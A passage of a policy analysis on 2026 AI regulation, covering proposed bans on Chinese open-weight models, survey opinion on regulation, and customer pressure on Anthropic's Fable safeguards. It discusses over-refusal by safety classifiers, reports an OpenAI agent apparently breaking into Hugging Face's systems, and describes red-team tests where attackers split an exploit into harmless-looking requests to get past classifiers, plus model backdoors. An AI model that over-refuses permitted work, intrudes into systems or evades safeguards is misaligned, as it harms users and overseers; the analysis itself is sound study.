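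Whether Doshi is right depends largely on how much a startup spends on models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the price of Zhipu's GLM 5.2 at roughly a fifth of that of leading American models. Suppose a startup with $2 million in revenue spends $200,000 on a Chinese model and $1.5 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $300,000. At five times the price, its model bill would be $1 million and it would lose $500,000 a year. If its original model bill were only $20,000, its profit would fall from $480,000 to $400,000. Doshi could therefore be right about companies that use models very heavily and wrong about most others. Even the heavy users could raise their prices or try a cheaper American model before closing.

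### The letter from chip and cloud companies

On July 24 Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang shared a separate letter defending open-weight models in general. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 by the end of that day, and PPC Land reported 77 a few days later. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which hosts the letter.

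The letter argues that open models lower prices, keep customers from being locked in to one provider and help defend against cyberattacks. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". CNAS (2026), a security think tank, notes that the letter never mentions China. Many companies could therefore sign it without taking a position on Kimi, so its 270 signatures are weaker evidence of opposition to a ban than the startups' 200.

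Many signatories sell or rent out the hardware that open models run on. Moonshot describes Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory. A startup that downloads Kimi for free will probably run it on computers rented from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or CoreWeave, all of which signed. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell the chips, signed too. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia, which makes other buyers of its chips more valuable. The letter also asks the government to expand startups' access to computing power, which would increase demand for these companies' chips and cloud services.

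Downstream businesses signed as well, including DoorDash, Notion and Corridor, which employs the organiser of the Free Fable letter. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Businesses can benefit from that pressure even if they don't use Chinese models.

### Customers against their suppliers

In the June dispute, labs and their customers both wanted the government to restore access. A ban on Chinese models would hurt many of the same customers but could help the labs by removing their cheapest competitors.

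Suppose a company earns $5 million a year using Claude and could earn $4.7 million after paying to switch to Kimi. Its dependence on Claude, measured by the earnings it would lose by switching, is $300,000. If a ban removes Kimi and the next-best option would leave the company with $3.5 million, its dependence rises to $1.5 million. The company could keep selling the same products, but Anthropic could charge it up to $1.5 million more before it left. Even a company that is happy with Claude therefore has a reason to oppose a ban on Kimi. Businesses complained in this case to keep the option of leaving, whereas the theory of exit and voice usually treats leaving as a substitute for complaining.

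David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a July 27 post on behalf of the company that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. Both accounts could be true, since the anonymous source did not name a lab and the claim covered the labs' allies as well as the labs.

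Amodei wanted stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could also keep future open models off the market, so startups that opposed SB 1047 for that reason might oppose the tests too.

Contrary to what Sacks would have predicted, OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may sell, a few weeks after officials had limited GPT-5.6. OpenAI also had little to lose by signing if it expected the ban to fail, and signing may have pleased developers.

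### How good the alternative is

Chinese open models came close to the frontier during 2026 but did not reach it. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 on June 13, the day after Fable went offline. R Street, which opposes restrictions on open models, says GLM 5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models. Moonshot acknowledges that its Kimi K3 does not match the best proprietary models overall.

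Chinese models were about five months behind American ones in cybersecurity. According to the House committees' report, an American lab found in September that Zhipu's newest model was about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That delay hardly matters to a customer-support company, but it could matter a lot to a security firm whose competitors use the latest models.

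An open model can be the better choice when a lab's safeguards cause false refusals. According to *美企联名“说不”* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper 人民日报, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with several American closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, which traced the attack within hours. The newspaper has an obvious interest in telling this story.

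How hard it is to switch models varies widely even within one company. DoorDash told the House committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Gioino reports that the company plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese models. Its API supplier therefore risks losing the routine work while keeping DoorDash as a customer.

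China could also restrict access to its open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. According to the House committees, some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. American companies could keep the copies they had downloaded, but those copies would fall further behind newer models each year.

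### Whether customers switched after June

*China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of AI workloads worldwide had already risen from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes growing business interest after the shutdown, but this doesn't show that use increased.

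Figures for American companies' use of Chinese models conflict. People's Daily, without naming its source, reported in August that Chinese models' share of these companies' tokens was above 30% every week and had peaked at 46%, but OpenRouter had recorded 58% in July. Cotton cites an estimate, which he attributes to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. That estimate would include both startups that use Qwen for one minor feature and startups that could not operate without it.

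Use of downloaded models is particularly hard to count. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so both would be missing from the developers' sales figures. The available data cannot show how many customers left a lab because of the June order.

### The case for restriction

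The House committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model could be harder to remove, because a company can modify it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

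A Chinese model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Running the model in the United States makes it much harder for data to reach China directly, but it does not remove a backdoor from the weights. Cotton argues that audits give only limited assurance. If he is right, a government that waits for proof of a backdoor may get it only after someone has used the backdoor.

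The July letters arguably give lawmakers a reason to act early if they think they may eventually need a ban. If 200 startups already believe that a ban would destroy hundreds of companies, the opposition will probably be larger after another year, when more businesses depend on the models.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, as the industry letter concedes. The House committees report that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model. They also describe an attacker who used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn.

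But preventing Airbnb from using Qwen would not have stopped that attacker. Amodei makes this objection, though he agrees that open-weight models can be riskier than closed ones because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. The danger from attackers is a better argument for testing models before release, which would require China's cooperation. The case for banning American businesses from using Chinese models rests more on the risks of backdoors and of relying on them.

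### What the government decided

The administration's voluntary testing framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and the policy on Chinese models remained unresolved, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. By mid-October the government had neither imposed a general ban nor blacklisted Chinese labs over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

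It is unclear whether the letters influenced this, because a ban may never have been likely. The administration had already rejected similar measures in 2025 without a startup campaign. In June it held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A White House official dismissed the July reports of a ban as speculation.

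In November the administration restricted China's remote access to advanced American chips, which could slow Chinese labs without taking any existing model away from American businesses (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). On November 20 the House committees recommended building an American alternative and keeping better track of which models companies run. They also cautioned companies against using Chinese models (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

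## What surveys and user protests show about public opinion

About 200 startups defended Chinese models in public. Downstream businesses also have millions of customers and employees who could object to losing a model, but US surveys from 2025 and 2026 show little sign that they would. Heavy AI users are more optimistic about AI than other people, but most of them still want the government to regulate it more.

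The surveys mostly measure how often people use AI, not how much they would lose without it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day counts as a heavy user but has no money at stake.

### Views on regulation by level of use

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, though about half of adults used chatbots and a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

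These figures combine heavy users with people who never use AI. Age is a rough proxy for use, because younger adults use chatbots more. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. But the pattern depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of likely voters, found that 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older.

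*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the best evidence on opinion by level of AI use. Researchers twice asked a representative sample whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Non-users are those who had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day.

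| Group and dates in 2026 | People | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users, February 17 to March 20 | 195 | 67% | 18% | 14% |
| Light users, February 17 to March 20 | 585 | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy users, February 17 to March 20 | 546 | 60% | 34% | 5% |
| Non-users, June 16 to July 19 | 253 | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light users, June 16 to July 19 | 583 | 70% | 21% | 8% |
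| Heavy users, June 16 to July 19 | 483 | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users were somewhat less likely to want more regulation, but they were also the least likely to say there was too much, and were more often satisfied with the current amount. The eight-point gap between heavy users and non-users in the summer could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about nine points. Party made a much bigger difference, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answering "too little".

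The groups differed much more in their optimism. In the summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, compared with 9% of non-users. Even among those who expected a "very positive" impact in the earlier survey, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

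The second round of interviews began four days after the government withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the order had caused a public backlash, the share saying "too much" should have risen, but it stayed at about 8%. This is a weak test, because few respondents would have lost anything. In February, only 6% of adults told Pew that they ever used Claude.

Other, less precise polls also found that most users want regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) surveyed 1,000 registered voters online between December 4 and 8, 2025, for Navigator, a progressive polling project. It found that 60% wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society, including majorities of both users and non-users. An undated survey by the Logit Group, a market-research firm, found that more than three quarters of users and of non-users wanted stronger regulation for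 safety "even if it limits innovation or introduces political interference".

People who rely on AI at work can also want more rules because of its effects elsewhere. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests. She was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulation and worried about AI's effects on children. A rule protecting teenagers from companion chatbots would probably not affect her use of AI at work.

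None of these surveys isolates people whose income depends on access to a model. The closest measure comes from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports that 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026, but its published summary gives no separate figure for these workers' views on regulation.

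### Enthusiasts adopt AI first

Even if heavy users opposed regulation much more than other people, this would not prove that using AI had changed their minds, because people who already liked AI would have been the first to try it.

Suppose that 400 people in a town of 1,000 are enthusiastic about AI and 600 are sceptical. Of the enthusiasts, 55% want more regulation, compared with 75% of the sceptics, and using AI doesn't change anyone's opinion. If 70% of the enthusiasts and 30% of the sceptics become heavy users, the heavy users will be 280 enthusiasts and 180 sceptics. About 63% of them will want more regulation, compared with 71% of everyone else. Annenberg found almost exactly this gap in the summer, but in this example dependence causes none of it.

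Enthusiasm for AI could also hide an effect of dependence on people's views of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 and found that support for regulation increased with education, income and knowledge of AI. If well-informed people also use AI more, their support for regulation could offset any tendency of people who depend on AI to oppose it. So the small gap in the Annenberg survey does not show that dependence has little effect.

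Workers whose employers require them to use AI would make a better comparison group, since many of them did not choose it. But they could welcome a restriction that their employers oppose, because their financial interests may differ. The owner of a translation business may fear losing the model that makes the business profitable, while a translator there may fear losing their job to it. In the earlier Annenberg survey, 31% of heavy users were worried about losing work to AI, slightly more than the 26% of non-users.

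### What business owners told their associations

The most widely used figure on business opinion comes from a survey paid for by the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes state AI laws. *U.S. Chamber's Latest Empowering Small Business Report* (2025) reports that 77% of small businesses that use AI said limits on the technology would hurt their growth, operations and bottom line. The Chamber and Teneo Research surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees between June 6 and 26, 2025, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*.

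Because 58% of the businesses used generative AI, the 77% represents about 45% of all those surveyed. "Limits on the technology" could also mean anything from a ban on chatbots to a safety test that only Anthropic and OpenAI have to perform. And a business can expect a rule to be expensive without opposing it, just as a restaurant owner may complain about the cost of hygiene inspections and still want every restaurant to have them.

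The Chamber later described the result more narrowly. *Defining the Future of Business*, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce publication, lists the report among the Chamber's achievements and says it proved that "patchwork AI regulations" would harm 77% of small businesses using AI. A patchwork of state laws doesn't necessarily limit the technology, since 50 different disclosure rules would leave every model on sale. A national ban on releasing dangerous models would limit it without creating a patchwork.

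In the same survey, 65% of the owners worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024, according to CIO Dive. This is good evidence that small businesses want uniform rules, though few state AI bills concern safety.

Owners' descriptions of how much they need AI vary even more. The Connected Commerce Council's *The Digital Advantage for Small Businesses* reports that 53% of 4,004 leaders of small and mid-sized businesses called AI tools "already critical" to their success. Amazon and Google have both funded the council. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses*, 93% of owners said AI had helped their business, but only 14% were fully integrating it into core operations. Babson College and David Binder Research surveyed the 1,256 owners, all participants in the bank's small-business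 programme, between January 27 and February 4, 2026. These participants may be more ambitious than the average owner, so 14% may be too high for small businesses in general.

A business owner who calls AI critical in a survey may mean that the business needs some chatbot, not one particular lab's frontier model. A florist who uses Claude to write advertisements could switch to Gemini in an afternoon, so these survey answers are a poor measure of dependence.

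There seems to be no comparable survey of software developers' views on safety rules. This is a serious gap because developers build the products that run on APIs, so they would know better than most owners how hard a model is to replace.

### Costs and catastrophes in the question

A survey question can make a safety rule sound expensive or necessary, depending on what it mentions. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a question that named extreme risks, such as AI creating bioweapons or evading human control. Voters preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

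Rutgers offered a more balanced choice, and respondents preferred strict regulation because of AI's potential risks to minimal regulation to promote innovation by 59% to 25%. Support was 19 points higher in the poll that mentioned bioweapons, but the two polls differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to that mention. "Minimal regulation" is a milder alternative than no regulation, the word "strict" may put people off, and likely voters are not a cross-section of all adults.

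Support for AI safety rules can remain high even when a survey question mentions a drawback. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

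Those are costs to the country, and most respondents would not notice them in their own lives. To measure how costs to businesses affect opinion, a pollster could ask whether voters would still support a rule that doubled the price of the software they use at work, or made it stop working for three weeks. Support might well be lower. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reported that 80% of 1,690 adults would let the federal government block a risky AI system, but some of them might think differently about a system they already used.

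Lundgren and Tallberg ran the best experiment on these trade-offs. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal's features varied at random, including whether it aimed to promote innovation or protect public safety. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety, and because the features were random, the aim itself caused the difference.

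People with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety less strongly than others. Many owners and managers of downstream businesses would belong to this group, so the finding fits the idea that they have more to lose from restrictions. But people in this group may just be more optimistic about technology. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and none of the proposals stated a cost to the respondent's employer.

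Support for a ban also depended on the alternative in the AI Policy Institute's poll. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban it, compared with 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. A business that wants to stop a strict rule would probably win more public support by proposing a milder one than by opposing all regulation. The startups that asked for targeted safeguards on Chinese models did roughly this.

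A poll majority may also matter less than its size suggests. Russell and colleagues found that few voters considered AI a top issue in December 2025. If most voters support safety rules but choose candidates for other reasons, a small group that cares intensely can still win, especially with help from super PACs.

### The protest over GPT-4o

The best-known protest by AI users was about a product change. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users complained on Reddit and X that GPT-5 was colder and gave shorter answers. Some described GPT-4o as a friend and said they were grieving. Others objected to lower message limits or said their writing routines no longer worked.

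Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and they had it again within days. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued the model. No developer protest described earlier won back so much so quickly. The concession also required little of OpenAI, which had never stopped running GPT-4o for API customers, and it pleased subscribers who could easily have cancelled.

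A second protest did not stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. When OpenAI announced the retirement on January 29, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With about 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. But by then most users had moved to newer models, so the company had much less to lose by refusing to keep GPT-4o.

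A dispute that came between the two protests involved something closer to a safety restriction. Critics had argued that GPT-4o flattered users in ways that could harm vulnerable people, and in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. GPT-4o users complained that OpenAI was switching them away from their chosen model mid-conversation. OpenAI explained the change but did not withdraw it, even though the same community had got it to reverse a product decision a month earlier. The safety measure did, however, affect fewer conversations than the August decision.

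People may protest the loss of a model because they are emotionally attached to it or because they depend on it economically, and a substitute is more likely to satisfy the second group. A copywriter who depends on GPT-4o for income will stop complaining once another model writes equally good copy, or if OpenAI pays for the lost work. A person who regards GPT-4o as a companion may not accept a more capable model or money in its place. By this test, much of the August protest was about attachment, because OpenAI had already given the users a model that performed better on most tasks.

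Emotionally attached users are also a minority. Only 4% of American adults told Pew they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support, while 38% of employed adults used them for work. More people have a practical interest in chatbots, but most of them can accept a substitute and have less reason to protest.

Downstream businesses lost nothing in August 2025 because GPT-4o remained available through the API. The protest therefore shows that consumers attached to a model can influence a lab, but not that a software company's customers would defend its model supplier against the government. A lab that wanted a consumer alliance like Uber's would probably find its most eager supporters among people like GPT-4o's users.

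### How to measure the effect of dependence

A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could help show whether enthusiasm or dependence explains the gap between users and non-users. Researchers would ask workers and owners about a specific rule before their businesses adopted a frontier model, and again after 6 and 12 months. They would also ask how much income each person would lose if access ended and how long switching would take. If enthusiasm explains the gap, it should exist before adoption. If dependence does, support for the rule should fall as the business builds more of its work around the model.

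The Annenberg survey already has part of this design, since 1,241 people took part in both rounds. But the published results give changes in individual opinions only for the whole sample, not for people who started using AI more. The group of heavy users also changed somewhat between spring and summer, so the rise from 60% to 63% in the share answering "too little" mixes changes of opinion with changes in who counted as a heavy user.

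An experiment could instead withdraw access from some participants at random. One group would lose its model with no good substitute, another would get a similar model in its place, and a third would keep its access. Comparing their support for a safety rule would show whether losing access changed their opinions and whether a substitute prevented this. The experiment would need about 1,400 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point change from 65% support.

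Such a study would be hard to run ethically. Taking away a model that someone needs to earn a living could harm them, but paying participants for their losses would remove the economic stake that the researchers want to study. The researchers could instead study real outages and government orders, if they had interviewed the affected firms beforehand and knew which models each used.

A lottery for trusted access would avoid most of the harm. If a lab had more qualified applicants than places, it could admit some at random and let researchers survey both the admitted and rejected applicants before the decision and a year later. Both groups would have wanted access, so they should be about equally enthusiastic. Researchers would need to ask about a rule that could remove the admitted firms' own access, not one that restricts only their competitors.

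## How customers affect what AI labs withhold

A lab can loosen its own safeguards without asking voters or legislators, and its customers may be able to push it to do so. The argument has four steps:

1. Safeguards cost customers time or privacy.
2. Customers complain, or move their spending to another lab.
3. The lab loses revenue, or expects to.
4. The lab loosens the safeguard, or avoids a similar one on its next model.

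Any of these steps can fail. Customers may complain but keep paying, or a lab may lose sales and keep the safeguard anyway. The best test so far is Anthropic's treatment of Claude Fable between June and September 2026. The evidence for the first two steps is reasonably good, but there is little evidence of lost revenue. Anthropic clearly gave way on data storage, but its changes to refusals may be due as much to better technology as to complaints.

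### Three months of changes

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed on Fable | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launched with nearly all biology blocked and a rule allowing 30 days' data storage | Strict from the start |
| July 1 | Added a cybersecurity filter after the government's order | More refusals |
| August 7 | Narrowed the biology filter | Fewer refusals |
| September 1 | Released Fable 5.1, allowed searches for software flaws, relaxed data storage | Fewer refusals, more privacy |

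The filters are classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers for danger and usually pass flagged requests to a weaker Claude model.

Anthropic knew in June that the classifiers would annoy people. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company promised to reduce false refusals as quickly as possible. It had chosen broad blocks so it could release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

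So commercial pressure can also increase false refusals. Programmers got Fable early because Anthropic was willing to turn away people with biology questions.

### What refusals cost

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At a 5% rate, a programmer who started ten sessions a day would trigger them about every other day. The rate would be much higher for a security firm.

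A refusal does little harm if the weaker model does the job nearly as well, but some tasks fail completely. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September release notes, gives both versions of Fable a zero on every task where the safeguards intervened in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions midway and that the blocks on biology became a running joke.

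### Complaints, departures and revenue

Joseph Perla founded a company that routes requests among different labs' models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Perla's business benefits when companies use several labs, and his users, like OpenRouter's, are unusually ready to switch. His account is good evidence that refusals can encourage customers to leave, but it doesn't show how many did.

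The effect of refusals on revenue is harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which he considers slow for the company. He blames Fable's data-storage terms, users' dislike of several Opus models, and competition from OpenAI's Astra, and he mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. If refusals had driven away 1% of third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $170 million, but nobody outside the company could detect that loss while prices, products and competitors were all changing.

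Anthropic could estimate how much business it loses to refusals by comparing customers who got many refusals with similar customers who got few. The comparison would be imperfect because the customers who get the most refusals do unusual work and may have other reasons to leave.

However, a lab can loosen a safeguard because it expects to lose sales, even if it hasn't lost any yet. In its September release notes, Anthropic says the new model addresses customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. That is fairly direct evidence that complaints reached the people making the decisions, though a company also has a reason to tell customers it listened.

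### Two classifiers with the same refusal rate

A fall in refusals could mean that a classifier has become more accurate or that it lets more dangerous requests through. Suppose customers send a million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones. The old classifier wrongly refuses 10,000 of the harmless requests and misses five of the dangerous ones. The lab then replaces it with one of two new classifiers:

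| | Old classifier | Better classifier | Looser classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Total interventions | 10,095 | 1,595 | 1,570 |
| Fall in interventions | – | 84.2% | 84.4% |

Customers would notice no difference between the two replacements. Both cut false refusals by 85%, and total interventions fall by almost the same amount because dangerous requests are rare. But the looser classifier misses six times as many dangerous requests as the stricter one.

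If each false refusal costs a customer $2 of time, either replacement saves customers $17,000. The looser one also lets through 25 more dangerous requests, so it does more harm than good if those requests cause more than $680 of damage each on average. Requests for help with petty fraud might not cause that much, but a single request that helped someone spread a disease could outweigh the savings many times over. Customers get the savings while most of the damage would fall on other people, so a lab learns a lot about false refusals from customer feedback and almost nothing about missed dangers.

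### What Anthropic's percentages measure

The 85% figure dates from the August update. Anthropic first described it as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks (cases where a weaker model takes over) across its products. In the September release notes, it covers only harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and compares the new classifier with the one at launch. Anthropic still sends professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development to weaker models, unless the user has joined a vetting scheme.

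Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a better classifier, and part from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, which the company had deliberately blocked before. If 4,000 of the 10,000 refusals in the example had been for such searches, allowing them would have cut refusals by 40% without any improvement to the classifier.

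Fable's July classifier had increased false refusals in ordinary coding, so some of the 60% reduction may just reverse the increase that the government dispute caused.

Anthropic had a decent safety argument for allowing searches for software flaws. Its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test on open-source software with about 830 starting points. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials. Opus 5, a weaker model that customers could already use for such searches, found one in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 turned flaws into the most serious kind of exploit on 17 targets, and Opus 5 did so on only four. Anthropic therefore allowed the searches, where its strongest model added little, and kept blocking exploits, where it added much more.

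It also kept the block on searching compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute software. Defenders usually have a program's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

### What the system card reports on missed cases

The cybersecurity results look more like those of the better classifier in the example. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning that they flagged essentially all of them. This is reassuring, but a classifier that catches all of 100 test cases could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, and real attackers disguise their requests.

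So Anthropic also had another AI model attack the safeguards. The attacker could call Fable up to 400 times per session and, when blocked, could go back and try something else. Its goals included building ransomware and stealing data. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5.

Outside testers had little success either. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers split an attack into harmless-looking pieces in ten sessions, and got an exploit in four of them after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to try 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline.

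Each request in the split attacks was one that Anthropic permits, so the classifier made no mistake by its own rules, but together the requests formed an attack. A count of missed requests would not reveal this weakness. Anthropic thinks weaker models could have produced similar results on their own, which would make these cases less worrying.

Anthropic disclosed much less about biology. Its August announcement says the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but neither the announcement nor the September release notes give a miss rate. The public therefore cannot tell which column of the table applies to the 85% figure.

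A miss rate would also be most useful for biology. In long test conversations about biological weapons, with the classifiers switched off, the new model behaved worse than Mythos 5. The instructions Anthropic gives the model in its chatbot improved the results, as did its production safeguards. A business that uses the API writes its own instructions, so safety there probably depends more on the classifier.

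### The data-storage rule

In June, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it store all traffic to its most powerful models for 30 days, to help it detect misuse and cyberattacks. Stored data can expose an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. But a bank or hospital may not want a supplier to keep its confidential documents, even for a month. Customers pushed back, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

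Anthropic responded with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic still checks it automatically for misuse. By default, the customer does any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, in industries such as finance, healthcare and law, and with the three cloud companies that resell Claude.

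This arrangement may be an improvement for both sides. A bank can investigate an employee who misuses Claude, and has strong reasons to. The arrangement is weaker when the whole organisation is dishonest, because the people reviewing the evidence would be the ones who created it. Much depends on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

The system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn, but Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data storage from September 1 until the system was ready. TechSpot describes the new terms as a shift from Anthropic's earlier position that storage was necessary for certain advanced models. A better classifier can't explain why Anthropic gave up the old protection before the new one was available. Customer pressure is the most likely reason. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI had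 recently previewed a very similar system, which would have made it easier for dissatisfied customers to leave.

The case also fits the prediction that large customers will negotiate in private. Hospitals and banks published no open letter, but more than 100 companies helped design the replacement.

Customers had a smaller effect on another rule. Anthropic made it harder to distil Fable 5.1 into a rival model by stopping new API accounts from editing certain parts of a conversation. The change will break a few customers' software, so Anthropic exempted existing accounts until its next models come out.

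### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI seemed to do the opposite with Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and, as its safety policy required, would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

On September 1, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to vetted defenders later.

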